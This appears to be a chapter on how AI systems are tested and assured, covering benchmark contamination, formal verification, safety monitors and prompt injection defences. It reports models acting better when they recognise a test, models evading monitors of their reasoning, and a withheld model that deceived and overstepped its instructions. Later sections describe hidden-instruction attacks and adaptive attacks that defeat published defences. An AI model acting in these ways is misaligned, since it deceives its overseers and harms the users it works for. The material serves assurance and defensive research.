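A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers are in a model's training data, since the model can then score well from memory. This can happen even when developers act in good faith, because they train models on huge collections of web pages. About 43% of the benchmarks in the review reused data from earlier ones, which increases the risk of contamination.

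*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang et al., 2025) describes a way to detect such memorisation. In SWE-bench, models try to repair real faults in public software projects. For this test, models saw only the description of a fault, without the project's files, and had to name the file that contained it. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench and 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Models can sometimes work out the file from the description alone, so the gap between the two figures is better evidence of memorisation than the 76%.

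Test authors can keep some questions secret or write new ones for each round. When researchers gave models new questions similar to GSM8K's, scores dropped significantly. The hospital has an advantage because its private recordings have never been on the web.

Scoring the answers is also difficult. About 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer, which doesn't work for a medical note because many different notes can be correct. About 17% used a language model as a grader. Such graders are fast, but earlier research has found that they tend to give higher scores to longer answers and to answers generated by the same model.

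Their errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the tool invents a medicine in 10 of 1,000 notes. A grader that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the good notes will flag about 59 notes, of which only 9 contain an invented medicine. If the hospital knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the total:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 1%.

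But if it believes the false alarm rate is 4%, the same formula gives 2.2%. Doctors therefore have to check a large sample of the grader's decisions, including those on notes it did not flag.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also be misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one example of each, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

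There is some evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The effect on a test result could be large. If a model misbehaves in 2% of real conversations but never in a test that it recognises, and it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.4%.

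Testers can respond by making tests more like real use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation (summarised in AI Brief, 2026) predicts how a model will behave after release. OpenAI studied the method using about 1.3 million de-identified real conversations and found that models were less likely to recognise that they were being evaluated. The predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the method predicted ten cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations, there was about an even chance that the true number was between 7 and 15. This is accurate enough to compare two models, but OpenAI based it on its own earlier releases, and a new kind of model may be less predictable.

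Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which may mention the test. OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade programs that monitor this reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows what the model can do rather than what it usually does. Overall, the model broke security and safety restrictions less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding still weakens any assurance argument that treats the absence of suspicious reasoning as evidence of good behaviour.

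### Testing an application: Singapore's pilot

The language model is only one part of the application the hospital will use. If the speech recogniser, the search of the patient's record, the language model and the filing program each work 99% of the time and fail independently, all four will work at the same time about 96% of the time. A better model cannot help if the recogniser transcribes the doctor's "fifteen" as "fifty". But a check against the pharmacy's list might catch the model's mistakes, so the application can also be safer than the model.

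Singapore tried this kind of testing in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the government agency IMDA, launched in February 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The applications came from ten industries (Damazo-Santos, 2025, *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses*).

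The rules required an application that was in use or about to be, so demonstrations did not qualify. An outside organisation had to test the application as well as the model. AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons why testing an application differs from testing a model. First, the same output may be acceptable in one place and dangerous in another. A hospital, for example, can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal help desk can. Second, an application connects the model to existing data and software, which adds places where something can fail.

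According to TechNode Global, the testers found that many risks depended on the industry, culture, language and organisation. The pilot therefore recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life. A general tester checking the note-taking tool might count wrong words, while a nurse would know that a missing "not" before "allergic" matters more than twenty misspellings. The pilot also found that people were needed at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Shameek Kundu, the foundation's director, said that the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust", according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency.

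IMDA drew on the pilot for its Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. AI Verify Foundation presented the kit in May 2025, and in July the two bodies opened a continuing version of the pilot. According to the OECD's entry, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), this version aims to make adoption easier, inform test standards and help an assurance market grow.

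Organisations that volunteer for outside testing are probably more careful than average, so the pilot cannot show how common faults are in deployed applications. It also did not compare the harm caused by similar applications with and without testing. It is better evidence about how to organise such tests and how much of the work must be repeated for each new use.

### Testing in real use: the Swedish mammography trial

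A randomised trial can show whether people are better off when a system is in use. Random allocation makes the two groups similar at the start, apart from chance differences, so researchers don't need adjustments like those in Waymo's human benchmark.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each X-ray. According to Lund University, in the other group a program gave each X-ray a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with the program, and its results do not apply to the program working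 alone.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Later cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

"Later cancers" are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. Their rate was the trial's main outcome. It was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, and if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

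The researchers had set out to show that AI was not much worse. Their protocol allowed at most 20% more later cancers, and the upper end of the interval, 18%, is just within this limit. The trial therefore supports the claim that hospitals can use AI to save radiologists' time without a large increase in missed cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduces the number missed.

The improvement in detection was statistically significant. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that about 82 and 93 more, respectively, were found over the next two years. Two random groups of this size should contain similar numbers of cancers, but doctors found about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Most of the 80 or so extra detections at screening were therefore not offset by fewer later cancers within two years. Some of these tumours might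 have caused symptoms later, in which case early treatment may help. Others might never have caused harm, and those women had treatment they did not need. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each.

Nearly five years passed between the first woman's assignment and the trial's publication. A trial that long is practical for a program that stays the same, but a supplier may replace a language model several times a year. The hospital could run a shorter trial of its note-taking tool by randomly assigning the tool to half of its doctors for three months and comparing the errors in the notes that both groups sign. Unlike a test of the drafts alone, this would measure whether doctors notice the tool's mistakes.

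### Testing as a gate, and who sets the threshold

Test results affect safety only if somebody acts on them. A developer can refuse to release a system until its test results are good enough. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

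The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a commercially important product. It is weaker evidence about how often an unsafe model would pass. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and the developer tests ten such versions in turn, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The final decision should rest partly on tests that the training team has not seen, so that the team cannot have fitted the model to them.

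A required check before public release also comes late if staff already use the model inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate measures for research, internal use and public release. The measures for internal use include alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

OpenAI sets these thresholds itself and can change them. It raised them in the summer of 2026, when it paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It restarted a large training run on 28 August under stricter requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Outsiders cannot easily tell which company was right if each measures its models against its own standard.

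The threshold can also fall. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). One defence of this policy is that holding back a model protects the public less when a similar one is already available. But a second unsafe system can still add to the harm, and if every developer adopts the same policy, the least careful one can lower the standard for all.

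There is good reason to involve developers in setting thresholds, because they know their tests best and can revise them within days when a new kind of failure appears. However, delaying a release costs them money, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Existing law does not fully resolve this conflict of interest. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require developers to describe how they assess serious risks, but leave many of the thresholds to the developers. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to explain how its practices align with both.

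OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed a starting point for safety standards that developers would share. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, does not think the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants the world to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

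The mammography researchers fixed their 20% limit before they analysed the results, so readers can check that they kept to it. Before testing a model, AI developers could likewise publish what they will measure and the worst result they will accept, while keeping the test questions secret to avoid contamination. A developer might still choose too lenient a limit, but regulators and customers could object before the release, and would notice if the developer later changed the limit.

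## Mathematical proof and protective monitors

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, including those no tester thought to try, but it establishes only the property that somebody wrote down. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, a lecture at the University of Tartu, Vojdani (2026) explains that testing produces concrete counterexamples but cannot show that a program has no faults. Formal verification, by contrast, produces proofs that a machine can check, but somebody first has to model the system, which takes a lot of work.

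Suppose a very small neural network slows the shuttle when it drifts from the centre of its lane. The input x is the drift in metres, from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and the output y is the reduction in speed in km/h. The operator wants to prove that y never exceeds 6, because harder braking could throw standing passengers. A network that always outputs zero would also have this property but would never slow the shuttle, so the operator has to write down and prove a second property that rules it out.

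### Verifying three neurons by hand

The network has two hidden neurons, a and b, and an output neuron that adds them:

a = max(0, 4x), b = max(0, −4x), y = a + b.

A hidden neuron is "off" when its output is zero and "on" when it passes on its weighted input. The first verifiers treated this as a problem in constraint solving. A solver looks for a value of x between −1 and 1 that makes y greater than 6, and considers each combination of on and off:

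- If only a is on, x is positive and y = 4x, which is at most 4.
- If only b is on, x is negative and y = −4x, which is also at most 4.
- If both are on or both are off, x is 0 and so is y.

No combination allows y to exceed 6, so the property holds for every drift in the range. If the limit were 3, the solver would find a counterexample, such as a drift of 0.9 metres, for which y is 3.6.

Verification is difficult because n neurons can have up to 2^n combinations of on and off states. ACAS Xu advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, and researchers have built a version of it from 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network has more than 10^90 possible combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a solver, Reluplex, that avoids examining most of them. Even so, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition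 (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished.

Newer verifiers mostly use bound propagation, which calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. Here a and b each lie between 0 and 4, so y lies between 0 and 8. This range is correct but too wide, because a and b can't both be 4. Since 8 is more than 6, the verifier has neither proved the property nor found a counterexample.

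It can then branch, which means splitting the problem and calculating the ranges again. For drifts to the right, b is 0, and for drifts to the left, a is 0. In both cases y is at most 4. The two cases cover every input, so this completes the proof.

The best tools also pass bounds through the network as straight lines instead of plain numbers. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most 2 + 2x and b is at most 2 − 2x. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 4 without branching. In a deep network, the lines still overestimate and the error grows from layer to layer, so the verifier also needs branching.

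### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The organisers of the annual competition for these tools presented the latest results in Lisbon in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, giving proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. The table shows its results on six sets of problems.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Problems |
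|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice to turn | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Prediction changes only as it should when sensor readings change | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| Classifying small photographs (vision transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
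| Recognising objects indoors | 466,000–7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The largest network was easier to verify than the small transformers, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons can switch between on and off within the set of inputs. These sets are often very small; in the indoor task, for example, the camera movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG16, and for most of their work nobody can specify the property to prove.

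Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. The competition included networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One of them classified 57% of the test photographs correctly, compared with more than 95% for ordinary networks. Its label was both correct and provably stable for only 35% of the photographs when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255.

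Verifiers are programs and can make mistakes. To catch errors, the competition organisers included some problems with known answers and others with hidden counterexamples. The winner gave one incorrect result, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool reported 123. Most problems with known counterexamples had been removed from that set, so false proofs would probably go undetected.

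Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually output a full proof that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

### The gap between pixels and pedestrians

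A proof about a network's numbers is only part of a proof about the system. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide the task into three proofs. For the shuttle, the first would show that nobody gets hit if the software detects everyone within 15 metres. The second would connect "a person within 15 metres" to a set of possible camera images. The third would show that the network detects a person in every image in that set. Verifiers help with the third proof, but the second is usually missing because nobody can define the set of all images that contain a person.

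The competition's safeNLP problems concern networks that sort the questions people put to a chatbot, for instance to recognise requests for medical advice. A language model first turns each question into a list of 30 numbers. Researchers reworded each question in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked for a proof that the network sorts every point in the box correctly. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a patient's wording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence.

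Some useful properties do not need this connection. Collins Aerospace supplied the networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, and one of the properties it specified is monotonicity, which means, for example, that the predicted life should not go up when a reading that indicates wear goes up. A metamorphic test checks this relation for selected pairs of inputs, whereas a proof covers every pair in the stated range. Seven tools solved all 62 of Collins's problems. The 17 counterexamples are as useful as the proofs because engineers can examine each one and decide whether it matters.

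### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation has to follow the calculation through every layer. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this label cannot change if the image changes by less than

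R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB is the highest probability of any other label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds overlap. If the image changes by 0.5, the share of copies with the original label can fall from 99% to 91% at worst. If it changes by 1.16, the share can fall to 50%, and another label could be equally common.

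R limits the total change to the image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If all of them change equally, a radius of 1.16 allows each to change by 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73, which falls outside the radius. The guarantee therefore covers the faint alterations that some attackers use, but not a sticker on a road sign, a raindrop on the lens or a slight turn of the camera. It also shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

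The probabilities come from samples, so the guarantee has a confidence level. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that pA is at least 0.99. Raising the confidence to 99.9% requires about 690 copies. Running a network hundreds of times for each image may take too long for a vehicle that has to brake within half a second. Stronger noise increases R for given probabilities, but it also hides details, so the network makes more mistakes.

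### Proving the guard instead of the network

Engineers can also verify a simple program that limits what the network can do, instead of verifying the network itself. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state it cannot recover from.

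For the shuttle, the simple controller could just apply the brakes. At 30 km/h the shuttle needs nearly 13 metres to stop. If the monitor measures the clear distance ahead ten times a second, the shuttle can travel another 0.8 metres before the next measurement, so the monitor has to brake whenever the distance is below 13.7 metres. The proof is that at each measurement, either the monitor brakes with enough room to stop, or enough room will remain at the next measurement. This holds whatever the network does, as long as a separate limiter keeps the speed below 30 km/h.

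The proof assumes that the obstacle stands still. If a person walks towards the shuttle at 1.5 metres per second, they cover four metres before it stops, so the monitor needs a limit of 17.7 metres. If wet leaves also reduce the braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, the limit must rise by almost four more metres, because the shuttle takes longer to stop and both it and the person travel further. If the engineers leave out such conditions, their argument is valid but unsound, because it rests on false assumptions.

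The monitor can greatly reduce the risk when it fails independently of the network. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those commands. Harm then occurs on one trip in ten million. But if both use the same laser sensor, and it does not detect people in dark coats, the monitor will miss the same people as the network.

A monitor also needs a safe fallback. Stopping is usually safe for a campus shuttle, but not on a railway crossing, and needless stops can injure passengers. A monitor for a travel-booking agent can block any payment above €500, but it can't check whether a night in an airport is acceptable to the traveller, because nobody has written a rule for that.

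### Aviation

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. The American F-16 fighter has had such a system since 2014, with the pilot in place of the unproved controller. The system compares the predicted path of a recovery manoeuvre with a terrain map, and rolls the wings level and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. This is a good use for a monitor because the terrain stays the same and engineers can state the safety property precisely.

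Rules for approving AI in civil aircraft are still incomplete. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) distinguishes four levels of AI. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without a link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 the agency proposed a new version that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and it accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

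These papers are guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to implement the EU's AI Act in aviation. The specifications cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA also planned to issue a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation, according to Bailey (2025) in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*.

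EASA asks for evidence that the network performs its function within its declared operating conditions, including evidence that the model generalises to new data and is robust, but it does not require a proof of the whole network. Proofs like those in the Collins problems can supply part of this evidence. EASA also accepts the reasoning behind a guard in one case. An AI tool that an aviation organisation uses in its work may not need formal approval if its outputs are fully and independently verified.

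Manufacturers also need an agreed method for meeting such requirements. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019, which is writing one standard under two numbers. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the standard as guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning, and gives June 2026 as the planned publication date. The draft was open for public comment in August and September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). However, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still lists the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for some supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning.

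### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from single components to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines what must not happen, in terms of that model. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The paper ranks world models by level, starting at level 0, where there is no world model and the developers' assumptions remain implicit in the training data. At level 1, the world model is a trained network that simulates the world but that nobody can inspect. A model that engineers write by hand would be at level 4 or 5.

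Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that proof may be the only guaranteed way to control AI far more intelligent than people, since even such a system "can't do what is provably impossible". In their plan, AI may write both the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark adds that developers should stop assuming they will deploy powerful neural networks directly. If a network discovers a useful algorithm, people could deploy ordinary verified code that implements it.

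Critics mostly doubt the world model. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that guarantees about the physical world would require models and measurements that nobody has, such as those of human biology. Even a model as small as the shuttle's can have this problem. If it assumes that people move no faster than walking speed, a proof can show that no collision is possible, but a child on a scooter can still ride into the shuttle's path.

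A proof about a model may not hold for the real system, even when that system is a video game. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), an AI system worked out the rules of games by playing them, then proved in the proof language Lean that certain outcomes were impossible. Lean checked every deduction from the model. The researchers then checked the model's conditions against the real game programs and could extend five of the six proofs to them. The paper also mentions an earlier model that predicted every sampled move of a game correctly but still lost because it lacked a key rule. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), likewise concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to rely on.

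Supporters can reply that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also calls for people to be able to audit the model or monitor it in use. The shuttle could measure how fast people move and slow down when someone exceeds the assumed speed. This reply is strong for a vehicle, where a few physical quantities determine most of the harm and a fallback exists. It is much weaker for a general-purpose agent, because nobody has a usable model of how its messages will influence people, or a formal definition of the harm those messages might do.

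### Do AI-written proofs change this?

Proof used to take so much labor that few projects could undertake it. Gerwin Klein and colleagues spent about 20 person-years on the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, and announced the proof in 2009. AI is greatly reducing the labor required. It has already written Lean proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In his talk, Tegmark reported that AI wrote verified code in 27% of attempts in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and he expected rapid improvement.

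Vibecheck, the tool that placed second in the 2026 competition, is another example. Its two developers had Anthropic's Claude write it in two months. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track without an incorrect result. That is good evidence that AI can write a competitive verifier, although nobody has proved Vibecheck correct.

When AI writes a proof that a trusted program checks, the AI's reliability hardly matters, since the checker rejects any invented step. However, the check does not establish that the theorem is the one people need. Suppose an engineer asks an AI to write a braking monitor and prove that "the shuttle never hits an obstacle that the monitor has recorded". A monitor that never records an obstacle satisfies this specification, so the checker will accept the proof. Someone who understands the shuttle has to read the specification and notice the loophole. *Safety Is Π₁,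 Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) sets out two conditions that must hold but that no proof checker can confirm: the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by it, and the model in the proof matches the deployed system.

Aviation's accident record suggests that cheaper proofs will help least with the industry's worst software failures. Among modern aircraft accidents attributed to software, Bloomfield and Rushby found failures of validation but none of verification. Most other software has been verified far less than an autopilot, so it has more to gain from cheaper proofs. A small company that could never have paid for a proof of its braking monitor may now be able to afford one, and could spend the money it saves on testing its brakes on wet leaves.

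## Assuring security against attackers

A monitor that misses one dangerous command in 10,000 protects the shuttle well against accidents, but it may offer little protection against an attacker, who can search for a command the monitor misses and then send it repeatedly.

### What an adversary changes

Suppose a travel company offers an agent that books trips, and the agent obeys an instruction planted on a web page 1% of the time. If such instructions appeared rarely and by chance, the company might tolerate this error rate. But an attacker can try 500 times, and the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is

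1 − 0.99^500 = 1 − 0.0066 ≈ 99.3%.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same 1% chance, whatever happened on the others. If all 500 attempts use one idea, and the agent either always falls for it or never does, the attacker's overall chance may be little more than 1%. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 500 attempts. The calculation also assumes that nobody intervenes. If the company blocks the attacker's website after ten attempts, the chance falls to 9.6%, at least until the attacker registers another site.

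To keep the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts below 5%, the agent could obey at most about one planted instruction in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure would support that limit for random errors, but an attacker looks for inputs that the testers did not try. A security claim therefore has to specify the attacker as well as the system. For example, the company might claim that a fraudster with a month, €10,000 and the ability to publish web pages cannot make the agent pay an unapproved seller.

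### What the attacker controls

The main classes of attack differ in what the attacker controls.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Example of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | The input to the model | The shuttle misreads a road sign |
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | A spam filter lets through one sender's messages |
| Hidden instructions | Content that an agent reads while working for somebody else | The booking agent pays the wrong seller |
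| Theft | Questions to the model, or access to the place where it is stored | A competitor copies the model, or an outsider learns what was in a patient's record |
| Supplier compromise | A component before the developer receives it | The developer installs an altered model |

Security researchers call instructions hidden in content a model reads "indirect prompt injection". People often confuse this with a jailbreak, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. A filter for suspicious user requests may not detect a suspicious sentence on a hotel's website.

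Attackers can sometimes steal sensitive information without breaking into a system. In model inversion, an attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from the model's answers. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, which can reveal, for example, that someone was a patient at a certain clinic.

### Threat model, requirements and design

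Assurance against attackers starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. The travel company might consider a fraudster who wants money or copies of passports. The fraudster can publish hotel pages and send emails to travellers, but cannot log in to the company's servers. A dishonest employee could log in, so the company needs a separate threat model before it can make any claim about security against employees.

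The company should also assume that the fraudster knows how its defences work. Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed this principle for military ciphers in 1883, because a defence that depends on a secret design fails when the design leaks.

Engineers then turn the threat model into security requirements. A good requirement is specific enough that people can agree on whether a test result violates it. For example, "No text from a web page or an email can make the agent pay a seller who is not on the approved list" is much better than "The agent resists hidden instructions".

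Next, the designers assume that an attacker controls the model and ask what damage the model could do. They could give the agent a payment card that works only with approved sellers and has a limit of €1,000 a day. The attacker could then waste at most €1,000 a day, however easy the model is to deceive. The designers could also keep passport copies in a separate program that sends them directly to the airline, so the model has no copies to give away. These limits make the agent less convenient, since somebody has to approve a €1,400 trip. People who must approve many payments may also stop checking them.

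Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a more general design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model sees only the user's request and plans the steps. Another reads the web pages but cannot use tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it before the agent acts. A hotel's page can still give a false price, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The design works less well when a user asks the agent to "do whatever the organiser's email recommends", because the email then has to determine the steps.

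### How published defences fared under adaptive testing

Many developers test a defence by replaying a fixed set of known attacks. In adaptive testing, the testers know the defence and keep changing their attacks to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used programs that propose attacks, score the results and improve the most promising ones. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

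The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The table gives some of the results for prompt injection.

| Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions that remind the model of the user's task (two defences) | Above 95% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks (MetaSecAlign) | 96% |
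| A separate filter that looks for attacks (four products) | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| A second run with a harmless task, to see whether the agent still takes the same actions (MELON) | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, and against the extra instructions as little as 1% of the time. A buyer who saw only those figures would have thought the defences worked. Keeping MELON's design secret would have prevented only a minority of the successful attacks on it, which also supports Kerckhoffs's principle.

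People still found attacks that the programs missed. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in every scenario at least one of the competition's participants succeeded. This does not mean that a typical participant would succeed, but a company with a public product also faces many attackers, and one success may be enough to cause harm.

These percentages do not predict how many real attacks would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and did not try to measure the resources needed to break each defence. Their program for attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a company can hide. The defences also faced different tests, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The study is strong evidence that these defences do not stop a determined attacker, but it does not show that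 they are useless. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited way to block unsophisticated attacks.

Zhan and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), they bypassed all eight of the defences against hidden instructions that they tested, with success rates above 50%. By contrast, *PromptArmor* (2025) reports consistently low success rates for adaptive attacks on its own defence. Its developers used one automated method and selected the five best attack templates it produced. This is better evidence than a fixed test would give, but other automated methods or human attackers might still succeed.

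Researchers have since extended adaptive testing to agents that use websites. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines its attacks separately for each defence. For defences that raise alarms, an attack counts as successful only if the agent takes the harmful action before the first alarm. The test also includes a weaker attacker who cannot test attacks on the target and has to reuse pages developed against another agent. Comparing the results for the two attackers can help a company estimate how much security it gains by limiting outsiders' access to its agent.

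*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that the defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to rely on things an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. The travel company therefore has good reason to spend money on limiting the agent's powers before buying another filter. Even if a long adaptive test finds no successful attack, one that nobody tried might still work. Mathematical proofs of robustness can rule out untried attacks, but only those that make small changes to the input.

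### Provenance, signing and vulnerability handling

Testing a model is of little use if the company deploying it then installs a different one. To let the company check, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the model it tested, which the company compares with the hash of the file it received. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash, so the developer should also sign the hash with a secret key. Only someone with that key can produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

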